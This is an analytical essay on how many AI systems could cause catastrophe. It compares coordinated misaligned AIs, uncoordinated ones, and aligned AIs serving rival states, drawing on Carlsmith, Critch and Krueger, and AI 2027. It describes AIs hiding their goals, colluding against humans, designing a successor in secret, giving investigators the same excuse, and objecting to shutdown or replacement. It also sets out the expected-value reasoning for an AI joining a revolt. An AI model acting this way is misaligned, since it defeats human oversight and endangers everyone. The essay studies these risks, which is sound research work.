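# Catastrophe from many AI systems: misaligned AIs that coordinate, misaligned AIs that do not, and aligned AIs that compete

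## Three ways many AI systems could cause catastrophe

Some researchers argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill humanity or permanently take control of the future from humans. Many versions of the argument involve one AI system that overtakes every rival and can then do what it likes. The world might instead have many highly capable systems, owned by different companies and states, with none dominant. The single-system argument doesn't explain how catastrophe could happen in such a world, but it still could, in three ways. The AI systems might have goals that their owners do not share and cooperate against humans. Humans might also lose out to systems that have such goals but never cooperate. Or the systems might do exactly what their owners ask while the owners fight one another.

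All three kinds of catastrophe could arise in the same hypothetical world, where about forty AI systems do most of the work of running large companies, research laboratories and armies. The systems plan better than any human staff and are about equally capable. People still own the companies, sign the contracts and command the armies, mostly on the systems' advice.

In the *coordinated case*, most of the forty systems come out of training with goals their owners never wanted, and they hide this. A system that rebelled alone would fail, because its owner could use the others against it. Over several months, through the messages they exchange on ordinary business, the systems discover that they are all in the same position and agree on how to divide what they could take. On an agreed day, the military systems stop accepting orders, the systems that run banks and power grids lock out their operators,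 and humans have no system left that will help them.

In the *uncoordinated case*, the AI systems still have bad goals, but they never agree to work together, and some get in each other's way. One might buy up land and electricity for its own project, while another hides from regulators how much of a river's water its factories use. Companies that place few limits on their systems outgrow more careful ones. This is an example of *competitive selection*, in which the systems and practices that win resources spread, whatever their makers intended. Although no system has a plan for humanity, after thirty years people could own little that earns an income, and the governments they elect could control nothing of importance.

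In the third case, the *rival-principals case*, every system has the goals that its owner wants it to have. Suppose two governments dispute a strait, and each fears that the other's next weapons will leave it defenceless. Each asks its systems for the plan that best protects its own country, and gets a good one. The war that follows kills most of humanity, even though every system obeyed its orders. Both governments would have preferred almost any treaty, so the war is also a *bargaining failure*, an outcome worse for every party than an agreement they could have made. The likelihood of the rival-principals case depends partly on the *offense-defense balance*, which is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending, given equal resources.

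The world in these stories is *multipolar*: several AI systems, or several powers equipped with AI, have comparable capability and none dominates. The opposite is *unipolar*. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be an AI, but also a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a large population of independent agents who have all come to hold the same values. The coordinated case is therefore close to the unipolar one, because the coalition of AI systems becomes a singleton if it holds together after its victory. The difference is that the forty systems first had to find one another and strike a deal, which a lone dominant system doesn't need to do.

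### Alignment with a principal

In the rival-principals story, unlike the other two, the AI systems are *aligned*. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018), calls an AI aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. This definition concerns the AI's motive, not its competence. An assistant that buys apples because it thinks the operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges, has made a mistake but is still aligned. An aligned AI can also overlook a terrible side effect. It can build a misaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one, so a world that starts in the rival-principals case need not stay there. Christiano admits that the definition is extremely imprecise, partly because it is unclear how to apply a word like "motive" to an AI system.

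An AI system's *principal* is the person, company or state on whose behalf it acts. An *intent-aligned* system, or simply an *aligned* one, tries to do what its principal wants, whether or not that is good for anyone else. A *misaligned* system pursues goals that its principal does not want it to pursue.

Korinek and Balwit's *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) distinguishes *direct alignment*, in which a system pursues goals consistent with its operator's regardless of the effects on other people, from *social alignment*, in which it takes into account the welfare of everyone it affects. In one example, a developer named Ted wants a program that screens résumés without racial bias. He removes race from the training data, but the program infers race from names and addresses and still makes biased choices. This is a failure of direct alignment because the program does not do what Ted wanted. In another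 example, Mark builds a recommendation model to keep people engaged on a social network, learns that it sharply increases political polarization, and changes nothing. The model already does what Mark wants, so making it more obedient would not help anyone else. Korinek and Balwit look to laws, norms and governance to address such conflicts between an operator's goals and other people's welfare. The military systems in the story of the strait resemble Mark's model, with far more at stake.

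Christiano, in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), described a misaligned system as one that is not trying to do what we want it to do. That definition is clear enough with one AI and one set of human wishes, but "we" becomes ambiguous when two governments want incompatible things, because no system can do what both want.

Some writers use "misaligned" to describe the outcome of deploying an AI system rather than the system's motives. The research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) calls an unstoppable, world-changing AI system misaligned if humanity could not survive its deployment. It also counts any collection of automated decision-making units as an AI system, whether or not the units cooperate. Two obedient AI armies whose war makes the Earth uninhabitable would therefore be one misaligned system, even though every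 AI in both armies is aligned by Christiano's definition. Readers who switch between the two definitions can easily mistake a war between obedient systems for a revolt.

### Disempowerment and existential catastrophe

*Disempowerment* means that nearly all humans lose any real influence over what happens to them, though they may still be alive and even comfortable. It is a central step in the argument of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), in which AI systems seek power in ways that nobody intended, and this scales up until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity. Carlsmith specifies that this happens "in aggregate", so no single system has to disempower humanity alone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a slower path, in which current trends and incentives erode human influence over key societal systems without any overtly hostile AI.

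Carlsmith uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an *existential catastrophe*: the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. According to Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, this could happen through extinction, a collapse from which civilization never recovers, or a permanent dystopia in which civilization survives with little or no value. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* words it slightly differently, as an outcome that would annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. AI systems are arguably intelligent life that originated on Earth, so under Bostrom's wording, a future in which machines thrive and humans do not might not count as a catastrophe. Carlsmith makes it a separate premise that human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. In the comparison of the three cases, human extinction and permanent human disempowerment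 both count as existential catastrophes, whatever happens to the machines.

Both definitions require permanence, which a war can easily lack. Bostrom classes a world war fought with conventional weapons as endurable, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover.

### What counts as one system

Real AI systems are harder to count than the forty in the story, because anyone who has a model's parameters (the numbers that training produces) can copy them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers can spread the vast cost of training one system over millions of running instances. If a company runs a thousand copies of one model, it is unclear whether it has one agent or a thousand.

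Critch and Krueger count AI systems by operational separation. They count several systems when AI algorithms run on physically or virtually separate computing units, each with fast, dense connections among its own sensors, processors and actuators, and much thinner connections to the other units. By this definition, a thousand copies in different data centres that send each other short messages are a thousand systems, while one model running across a thousand tightly linked chips is a single system. Critch and Krueger accept that it can also be useful to view a group as a single composite system, but they warn that calling the group one "agent" skips over real problems, such as how much autonomy each unit should have and which unit is responsible for what.

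This method counts machinery and does not identify goals. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) take a legal approach. In their opening story, a homeowner lets an AI agent speed up a slow internet connection. The agent spawns seventeen copies of itself, which enlist other companies' AIs, and three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defense contractor's network. The original and its copies could count as one agent, because they started out identical, or as eighteen, because each has its own task and memory. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law needs two kinds of identity. *Thin* identity ties each AI's actions to a human principal. *Thick* identity picks out stable units with distinct, coherent sets of goals. Such a unit need not match any one model or running copy. Copies may share a single goal or work against each other, since an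 AI's goals come from its instructions and accumulated memories as well as its training.

Philosophers of mind face a similar choice. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reviews David Chalmers's candidates for the individual behind a chatbot's words. One is the model itself, an abstract function that stays the same in every conversation. Another is a physical instance on particular hardware, but one chip may process many conversations in parallel, and one conversation may pass through several instances. A third is a virtual instance, but a service can switch models halfway through a conversation. Chalmers proposes the *thread*, a series of virtual instances that carry on the same conversation in turn.

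Whether the copies would act as one matters more to an argument about catastrophe. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes a way to test this. Experimenters tell a model that an identical deployment is running elsewhere and ask whether that deployment is itself. They also have a maintainer propose to shut the model down and give its work either to an identical deployment or to an unrelated model that would do the job equally well. A model that objected to the unrelated replacement but accepted the identical one would be treating its copy as a continuation of itself, and many such models might coordinate with very little bargaining.

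The three cases depend on both the number of separately operating systems and the number of distinct sets of goals among them. A thousand copies of a system that all work toward one goal are close to being a single agent, and if they dominated the world they would fit Bostrom's idea of a singleton. If the copies instead serve a thousand rival customers, they are separate parties, though they still share the same flaws. A *correlated failure* occurs when many systems go wrong together because they share a design, training data or a developer. It can look like deliberate coordination from outside, even if the systems never communicated.

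The number of humans also matters. Critch and Krueger sort delegation by the number of people and then the number of AI systems: *single/single*, *single/multi*, *multi/single* and *multi/multi*. An institution counts as a single human if it is organized well enough for an AI system to treat it as one. They expect single/single arrangements not to last. Once one person can delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, outsiders will want a share in controlling it, its creators may disagree over how to use it or sell copies, and competing groups will try to reproduce it.

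Only the rival-principals case requires several principals. A single company with a large fleet of AI systems could face either of the other two dangers, and Critch and Krueger discuss both under single/multi delegation. The systems might coordinate badly and pollute or consume resources on a dangerous scale, or they might coordinate unexpectedly well and be able to bargain collectively with states.

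### Why the cases need different remedies

If engineers learned to align every AI system with its principal, the coordinated and uncoordinated cases would not arise, because both require misaligned AIs. The two governments would still go to war over the strait. Hammond and colleagues argue more generally that aligning AI agents with different actors cannot by itself prevent conflict when the actors' interests diverge.

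Research into how AI systems can reach agreements with each other, for instance by checking one another's commitments before they act, could help in one scenario and do harm in another. In the rival-principals story, such methods might have preserved the peace, because each side's systems could have verified that the other side was keeping to a treaty. In the coordinated story, they would have helped the misaligned systems trust each other sooner. Hammond and colleagues distinguish *conflict*, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate, from *collusion*, in which agents cooperate when people do not want them to. They also list *miscoordination*, in which agents with the same goal fail to work together. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that shared technical standards and good error handling can reduce miscoordination, whereas conflict and collusion arise because they benefit the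 agents, and may persist despite safety training.

Critch and Krueger recommend research on cooperation among AI systems but warn of its risks. If this research improves coordination among AIs faster than coordination between AIs and humans, it could push people out of economically productive work and leave them weaker. It could also produce "runaway coordination schemes" among AI systems. They suggest that protocols that let a human be one of the coordinating agents may be considerably safer in the long run than protocols that exclude humans, but note that the methods of 2020 did not seem well suited to including humans.

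## What each case has to assume

The three stories about the forty AI systems share some assumptions, but each also depends on assumptions that the others can do without. A critic who refutes one case may therefore leave the other two untouched. All three start from these premises:

1. Several AI systems, or several powers equipped with AI, have comparable capability, and none dominates.
2. Together, the AI systems outmatch unaided humans at the work that brings power, such as science, strategy, engineering and war.
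3. Humans never recover what they lose.

The second premise matters for different reasons in different cases. If the AI systems are misaligned, it explains why humans could lose a contest with them. In the rival-principals case, humans and AI systems are not in a contest, and the premise instead explains why governments and companies rely so heavily on their systems and why a war between them could be so destructive.

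### The coordinated case

This case adds four premises to the shared ones:

4. Enough of the systems are misaligned.
5. Each misaligned system expects to gain more by allying with the others than by siding with humans.
6. The misaligned systems can strike a bargain and keep it.
7. Their coalition can defeat humans together with every AI system that stays loyal.

If all seven premises hold, the coalition takes over and humans permanently lose control.

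Only some kinds of misalignment would give an AI system a reason to conspire. A system that only wants a high score on its current task gains nothing from a conspiracy that takes months. Carlsmith argues in a later essay, from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, that an AI seeking power in the usual way has to care about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough to win the power and then use it. An AI that must finish a coding task in ten minutes may not have time to steal extra computing power, even if it would be useful. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial reason to build AIs that plan over unlimited periods. But companies want AIs that can help a business grow over five years, and an AI could also acquire longer-range goals by accident. For example, its idea of harmlessness might include minimizing harm in the distant future.

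Such a system would oppose human control without necessarily hating humans. It would not need to be conscious either, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out. The step from having long-range goals to seeking power relies on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that power is useful for pursuing a very wide range of goals. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) defends this step, partly on the grounds that extreme power would serve many open-ended goals better than moderate power. It calls the argument credible but not yet established as sound.

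The number of misaligned systems depends on how strongly their flaws are correlated. *The polarity problem* compares a single superintelligent AI that has a 10% chance of being aligned with a large population of such AIs, 10% of which are aligned, and favors the population because humanity would then have some allies. But this assumes that each system's alignment is independent of the others'. If each of forty systems has a separate 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that none is aligned is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%. If all forty come from one training method that works for all of them or for none, the chance is 90%, the same as for a single system. Carlsmith thinks alignment is highly correlated among copies of one model, and that some correlation plausibly persists between companies that use similar techniques.

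A misaligned system also has to prefer the alliance to its existing position. Suppose an AI values control of all the world's resources at 100, a smaller share proportionally, a failed revolt at 0, and its present life under human control at 2. If it has a 1% chance of taking over alone, the expected value of revolting alone is only 1, so it stays loyal. An alliance of forty that divides the resources equally would give it 2.5 if the revolt succeeded, so joining is worthwhile only if the alliance has more than an 80% chance of winning. If humans treat the AI better, so that it values life under their control at 3, joining is not worthwhile even if the alliance is certain to win.

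These invented numbers illustrate why a large coalition can be more likely to win but less attractive to join. An AI that would be almost satisfied with a small share might accept worse odds, though a modest offer from humans might satisfy it too. Carlsmith adds that an AI may dislike what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing. He also asks why the AIs would choose a deal that excludes all humans over one that leaves some group of humans with a real share of power.

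### The uncoordinated case

Here, the AI systems need no bargain. The case adds these premises to the three shared ones:

4. Some of the systems are seriously misaligned.
5. Either one system's attack is enough to cause the catastrophe, or the separate actions of many systems add up to it.
6. Humans cannot exploit the rivalry among the systems to stop them.

Under the fifth premise, a single attack could be enough if defending against it is much harder than launching it, as might be true of an engineered disease. If the harm accumulates instead, no one system has to be especially dangerous. Carlsmith compares this to climate change. Each decision to deploy a risky AI system may add little to the danger, but many such decisions, made by people who do not bear all of the resulting harm, may add up to catastrophe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a related danger, in which successive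 disruptions leave societies less able to respond, until cascading failures cause an irreversible collapse.

This case can start from much cruder alignment failures than a conspiracy can. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) distinguishes two ways an AI system could acquire misaligned goals. *Specification gaming* occurs when the system learns the goal its designers specified, but that goal differs from what they intended. OpenAI once rewarded an agent in a boat-racing game for hitting targets along the course, and the agent drove in circles hitting targets instead of finishing the race. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when the system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but diverges from it later. An agent trained on mazes whose exits all have a green arrow might learn to look for green arrows rather than exits.

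Hadshar found strong evidence of specification gaming but only sparse and debatable examples of goal misgeneralization. Specification gaming had already done harm outside the laboratory. Designers trained a healthcare program to predict patients' costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because Black patients had less access to care and so cost less, the program rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. The program had no long-range plan and did not seek power. Hadshar concluded that it was still unclear whether specification gaming would ever be severe enough to threaten humanity.

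Much misaligned behaviour is harmful but does not threaten the whole future. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its goals, sends power to only one of two towns during certain storms. The people of the second town can still switch it off, because it does not resist. Crude failures like this could disempower humanity only if they occurred in systems that run most of the economy and that people could not or would not do without.

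The rivalry premise is needed because, when misaligned systems compete with one another, humans could correct the failures one at a time or ask one system to help contain another. Carlsmith describes a case in which one company's best model turns against its owners, people ask a second company's model to help stop it, and the second model then rebels separately. If the rebellions come years apart, humans may have time to deal with each one. An argument that depends on several rebellions therefore has to explain why they would come close together. Carlsmith suggests that a war or natural disaster could make seizing power more attractive to many systems at once.

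### The rival-principals case

In this case the systems do what their principals want, and the additional premises concern the principals:

4. The AI systems are aligned with principals whose interests conflict.
5. Either the principals fail to reach a bargain and fight, or competition forces them to take humans out of important decisions.
6. The resulting harm reaches existential scale.

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues for the version that ends in fighting. In its scenario, engineers learn to build AI that follows orders, and the technology spreads because stopping everyone else from building it would be risky or bloody. The result is a *prisoner's dilemma* with many players, in which each does better by attacking, whatever the others do, yet all end up worse off than if nobody had attacked. The game has only one round, so nobody can deter an attack by threatening to retaliate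 later, and whoever attacks first probably wins. The essay calls this outcome frighteningly likely but acknowledges good arguments that it is not inevitable.

Whether inspections could keep the peace depends on whether the situation is really a prisoner's dilemma. If each government would rather live in peace than win a war, they are playing a *stag hunt*, a game in which everyone is willing to cooperate as long as they trust the others to do so. Inspections that built this trust could then be enough. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, each side would gain by attacking a rival even if it knew the rival was peaceful, so a bargain would need some way to punish or prevent the attack.

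Competition could also gradually disempower humans without a war. In what *Against racing to AGI* calls "gradual aligned AGI takeover", each person or company uses AI that does what they intend, but those who rely on it less fall behind, so people hand over one decision after another to AI.

The last premise needs its own defence even if the principals do go to war, since humanity could recover from most wars.

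The cases differ most in the alignment failure they need and in who has to reach an agreement:

| | Coordinated | Uncoordinated | Rival-principals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alignment failure needed** | Long-range goals hostile to human control | Any serious failure, including crude proxy goals | None within a single system |
| **How many systems must fail** | Enough to beat humans and loyal AIs | One, if a single attack suffices; otherwise many | None |
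| **Agreement among AIs** | They make a bargain and keep it | None | None against their principals |
| **Conflict among humans** | Not needed | Not needed, though it makes a joint response harder | Essential |
| **Route to catastrophe** | The coalition seizes power | One attack, or the sum of separate actions | War, or competition that removes humans from decisions |

### Carlsmith's six premises

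Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand how gaining power over humans would affect those plans, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power. He gave each of his six premises a probability of being true by 2070, assuming the earlier ones are true. The table shows which premises each case can keep.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Coordinated | Uncoordinated | Rival-principals |
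|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems are possible and affordable | 65% | Keep | Keep, though cruder systems might do | Keep the capability; the other properties may not be essential |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Keep | Keep | Keep; rivalry strengthens the incentives |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | Keep, for long-range goals | Keep, and extend to cruder failures | Drop |
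| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended, high-impact ways | 65% | Keep, and add that they ally | Keep, or widen to other harmful behaviour | Replace with conflict between principals |
| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly all humans | 40% | Keep, and add victory over loyal AIs | Keep, and add that humans cannot exploit the rivalry | Replace with war or loss of human decisions |
| 6. Disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Keep | Keep | Keep, unless the war causes extinction |

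The product of Carlsmith's six probabilities is about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without revising the individual premises. He regards all these numbers as unstable. When he substituted low and high probabilities for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

His 40% for the third premise partly reflects his uncertainty about how hard safety will be in practice. A system only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets, and training that strongly penalizes visible power-seeking might help a lot. This uncertainty weakens both cases that involve misaligned AI, but not the rival-principals case, which assumes that alignment has succeeded.

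Carlsmith sets the threshold for the fourth premise at a trillion dollars of damage, and he expects some smaller failures to give warning first. Misaligned systems that wait for a coordinated revolt could deprive humans of much of that warning. In the uncoordinated case, failures might be visible for years and still continue because people would have to give up too much to stop them.

Carlsmith says the fifth premise depends on whether "*humans* have been left out", not on whether one AI system or many are in charge. No single person or institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees have little power compared with humans. Similarly, AI systems could compete fiercely with one another and still leave humanity with no influence. He thinks the human position would be tenuous if nearly all of the most capable systems were seeking power in misaligned ways and controlled most scientific and economic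 growth.

A trillion dollars of damage, which Carlsmith equates to about six Hurricane Katrinas, is still far from disempowering humanity. He puts the probability of going from one to the other at 40%, but that figure does not show how much of the risk comes from a lone AI, a coalition or many separate systems.

Carlsmith's argument does not cover the rival-principals case, because he explicitly leaves out scenarios in which AI systems "empower human actors in the wrong ways". He also leaves out misalignment that leads to catastrophe without any power-seeking, which excludes part of the uncoordinated case. He disagrees with Critch's view that researchers should focus on many humans delegating to many AI systems, and says he would feel substantially better if a single AI could be relied on to do what a single person wants. Someone who expects aligned systems to end up in a catastrophic war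 has less reason to find that reassuring.

Counting premises is a poor way to rank the cases. Carlsmith warns that people are reluctant to assign very high probabilities, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the total. He tried a three-premise version of his own argument, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. A short list can also combine several demanding assumptions in one sentence, as in the uncoordinated case's claim that separate actions "add up" to catastrophe.

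### How one case can turn into another

If misaligned AIs coordinate perfectly, the argument for catastrophe is the same as for a single misaligned agent. Systems that can make and enforce bargains without spending time or resources act as one planner, as do copies that share one goal. Critics can then no longer object that the alliance would fall apart, and have to argue that the planner would be aligned, would not want to take over, or would be too weak to do so.

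Carlsmith argues that claims about the incentives of a lone superintelligent AI often assume that it could take over easily and in many different ways. Such an AI would have little to fear from failure, and if it objected to one method it could choose another. The same reasoning applies to a group that can easily coordinate a takeover. Even copies of one model would not necessarily form such a group, because each might want power for itself.

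Misaligned AIs that start out uncoordinated can become coordinated by bargaining, and they need not bargain in advance. Carlsmith imagines one AI rebelling openly and others joining because they expect a share of the gains. These AIs might never have exchanged a message. *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk about how AI systems could disempower humanity, also describes simultaneous failures across many systems as a way they might "effectively coordinate". Monitoring the systems' messages could expose a conspiracy but would do little to stop systems that all respond to the same opportunity.

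The rival-principals case becomes the uncoordinated one if competition erodes the systems' alignment, for example because each side deploys new models without checking them properly. *Against racing to AGI* also notes that the first human-level systems could be safe enough while later, more powerful ones are not. The change could also happen abruptly, during a catastrophe that began with aligned systems serving rival powers. In the war over the strait, a few systems with hidden goals might have stayed obedient in peacetime, when any revolt would have failed, and then taken control once both governments were in disarray.

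### Why the three probabilities cannot simply be added

Estimates for the three cases often start from different assumptions. Suppose that there is a 50% chance that alignment fails in a world with many AI systems. If it fails, the coordinated case has a 20% chance of happening and the uncoordinated case a separate 10%. If alignment succeeds, the rival-principals case has a 20% chance. Adding the three figures gives 50%, but the overall risk is only half that, because alignment cannot both fail and succeed:

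0.5 × (20% + 10%) + 0.5 × 20% = 25%

This example treats the cases as mutually exclusive, but a real history might fit more than one. For example, a war between aligned systems could let misaligned ones take over. Adding the probabilities of two cases counts their overlap twice, so it has to be subtracted once. If each case has a 10% chance and there is a 4% chance that both occur, the chance of at least one is 16%, not 20%. Carlsmith's 5% already includes catastrophes caused by a lone AI, by a coalition and by many separate power-seekers, so adding a new estimate for coordinated takeover would count some of the same futures twice.

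A forecaster who changes one of the three probabilities also has to reconsider the others. Evidence that AI capabilities will stall should lower all three. Evidence that alignment is easy should lower the risk from misaligned systems but may increase the risk from aligned ones, because it makes powerful systems that obey their owners more likely. *Against racing to AGI* similarly says that catastrophic misuse may become more likely if takeover by misaligned AI turns out to be unrealistic.

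In the numerical example, misaligned systems account for 15 percentage points of the 25% risk and rival principals for the other 10. If engineers were certain to solve alignment, the remaining risk would be 20% rather than 10%, because the rival-principals case could then arise in every future. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk* argues that solving intent alignment might increase the total risk. In this example, that would happen only if catastrophe were more likely with obedient systems than with misaligned ones, which would require the rival-principals case to have a probability above 30%.

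## Which case published arguments and surveyed experts have assumed

The best-known arguments that AI could destroy or disempower humanity began with a single dominant system. Later writers considered several systems, often without saying whether they would cooperate. Fewer considered systems that obey rival owners. Researchers in one survey answered a question about a war made worse by AI, but the question did not specify whether the AI systems were aligned.

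### Arguments about a single system

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) set the pattern for later arguments. In its central argument, an AI goes from human level to far above it so quickly that no competitor can catch up. The AI then has a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to take complete control of the world, and it probably has goals that leave no room for human welfare. The argument depends heavily on speed, because if rival projects were close behind, the first AI would have to deal with their systems as well as with humans.

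Bostrom also wrote a chapter on multipolar outcomes, where the main danger is economic. Owners can copy digital workers cheaply, so wages fall towards the cost of running a machine, which may be far below what a person needs to live on. This can happen even if the digital workers are aligned and don't conspire. Bostrom adds that such a world might not stay multipolar, since one power could later pull ahead of the others or several could unite by treaty.

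Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the case of a single AI system in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their illustrative story follows one AI, Sable, that turns against humanity.

Other arguments refer to AIs in the plural without emphasizing that there are many. Richard Ngo, in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), argues that people will build AIs far more intelligent than humans, that these AIs will pursue large-scale goals that conflict with ours, and that they will end up in control of humanity's future. He calls this the "second species" argument. The comparison to humans and other apes fits both misaligned cases, because humans came to dominate other apes without first agreeing to do so.

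*AI Survival Stories* (2025), by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, starts from two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. It then sorts the ways humanity might survive into four main routes. Scientific obstacles could stop AI from becoming so powerful, or governments could ban the research. Failing that, the systems' goals might not lead them to destroy us, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that would. Rivalry among the AIs is not one of the four, although it could help people detect and disable the dangerous ones.

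### Seven takeover scenarios

By 2021, researchers had written more concrete accounts of how AI systems might take control. Three questions distinguish seven prominent accounts: whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, whether one system takes over or many do, and how the systems acquire bad goals. Bad goals can come from *outer misalignment*, where the training objective is badly chosen, like the boat-racing agent's, or from *inner misalignment*, where training produces a goal other than the objective.

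| Scenario | Growth of capabilities | Systems | Misalignment | Closest of the three cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid rise of one superintelligence (Bostrom, Yudkowsky) | Sudden | One | Outer or inner | None |
| Flash economy (Critch) | Sudden | Several | Outer | Uncoordinated, but with a treaty among the AIs |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 (Christiano) | Gradual | Many | Outer | Uncoordinated |
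| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano) | Gradual | Many | Outer | Uncoordinated, with some collusion |
| Production web (Critch) | Gradual | Many | Outer | Uncoordinated |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 (Christiano) | Gradual | Many | Inner | Uncoordinated or coordinated |
| Soft takeoff (Kokotajlo) | Gradual | Many, then one | Outer or inner | None by the end |

None of the three questions concerns how the systems treat one another. Cooperation among them mostly affects when they could take control. In the second part of *What failure looks like*, for example, AIs that happened to share goals or were good at cooperating could pool their abilities and take control while each was still fairly weak. Otherwise, they might still take control later. Showing that AIs would cooperate badly therefore gives a reason to expect more time, but does not refute the scenario.

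The flash economy is the hardest scenario to assign to one of the three cases. Over several months, a handful of systems become superintelligent, and each comes to run a large share of one industry, such as construction or telecommunications. To avoid fighting, they agree to divide the Earth and the space above it into cone-shaped sectors. For the first year people enjoy free housing and plentiful goods. By the second they depend on the machine economy and can no longer oppose it, and eventually it uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen they need. The AIs make and keep a bargain, as the coordinated case requires, but the bargain only stops them from fighting each other, and humans die because production continues.

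Critch's two scenarios involve misaligned AIs if alignment means doing what humanity wants. But if a company's owners care only about output and their system maximizes it, the system is aligned with its principal. The disaster then belongs to the case of aligned AIs with rival principals, in the version where competition causes the harm.

Human rivalry is also a secondary factor in the gradual scenarios. People have no time to react when capabilities jump suddenly, but when capabilities grow over years, the author has to explain why people keep deploying systems that are visibly going wrong. The usual explanation is that companies and states fear falling behind. Every scenario on the list still ends with AI systems making the most important decisions in pursuit of goals that people would reject, which rules out a war between obedient AI armies.

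### An argument from numbers

A coalition of AIs might be able to defeat humanity even if none of them were much cleverer than a person. Suppose that in about 2036 someone builds the first AI able to do any job a human can do remotely. Estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra imply that the computing power used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to perhaps 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and their research could make each computer run more copies. They would have no bodies, but they could hire or blackmail people, operate robots and buy property through human allies.

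This reasoning supports one premise of the coordinated case, that a coalition of AIs could win. But it starts from the assumption that the AIs work together against humanity, so it is not evidence that they would form a coalition.

A common reply to people who expect many AIs to produce a balance of power also assumes that the AIs will coordinate. The reply is that the balance gives no protection if the AIs collectively want something that humans do not and are willing to coordinate to get it. That is true, but the two sides disagree about whether the AIs would be willing. There is some reason to expect they would be, since systems trained by similar methods might have similar goals or find it easier to deal with each other than with humans.

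Rival AIs could instead form alliances against whichever of them was growing strongest, as states often have. They could then outmatch a single rogue system, provided that enough of them were aligned and attacking was not much easier than defending. But the rivals might end the stalemate by dividing resources among themselves in proportion to their power, and they would not need to include humans in the settlement.

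### The deal in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes two misaligned AIs making a deal. An American company, OpenBrain, is racing a Chinese one, DeepCent, and OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that their best model, Agent-4, is working against them. The story then splits into two endings, and in the "race" ending an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests.

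By 2028 Agent-5 advises most of the senior officials in Washington. Only DeepCent's model, DeepCent-2, understands what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same if it could. The two models have somewhat different goals and "aren't trivially allies", but they agree to support each other's interests against the humans. Each then persuades its country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both countries give their AIs more factories and more control over their armed forces.

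In 2029 the two governments agree to stop the arms race and replace both AIs with a new one, Consensus-1. Its goals are a compromise between those of the two misaligned AIs, though it is supposed to want both nations to flourish. The following year it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Most of this looks to the humans involved like a dangerous rivalry that ended in a treaty.

An appendix explains how the replacement could work without trust. The two sides design the new AI together, then switch their computers over to it in stages while inspecting each other's progress. If one side breaks the deal when the switch is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs the new AI, as well as all of its adversary's infrastructure. Hiding data centres becomes riskier as the switch continues, because a growing share of each country's own systems is required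 to look for them.

The method only works if the designers can give a superintelligent AI exactly the goals they choose. It may also be difficult to copy an AI's values into a successor if they are hard to separate from the rest of its network, and two AIs that doubted the copying would work might prefer to fight. If the method did work, it would be as useful to loyal AIs enforcing a treaty between their governments as to disloyal AIs working against those governments.

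The appendix does not explain the earlier agreement. DeepCent-2 and Agent-5 become allies in 2028, before Consensus-1 exists, and the story does not describe what stops either from betraying the other before then. DeepCent-2 could also have exposed Agent-5 and asked the Chinese government for something in return. The only motive in the story is that the AIs would rather not fight each other. This explains why they want peace, but not why they prefer an alliance against humans to a deal with humans.

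In the other ending, people disrupt coordination even among copies of the same model. The committee votes to slow down, and OpenBrain locks the memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 share, so the copies have to message each other in English. Investigators then question isolated older copies about their research. The copies all come up with the same simple excuse, that the work is too complicated for humans to understand, but they contradict each other when the investigators ask for details.

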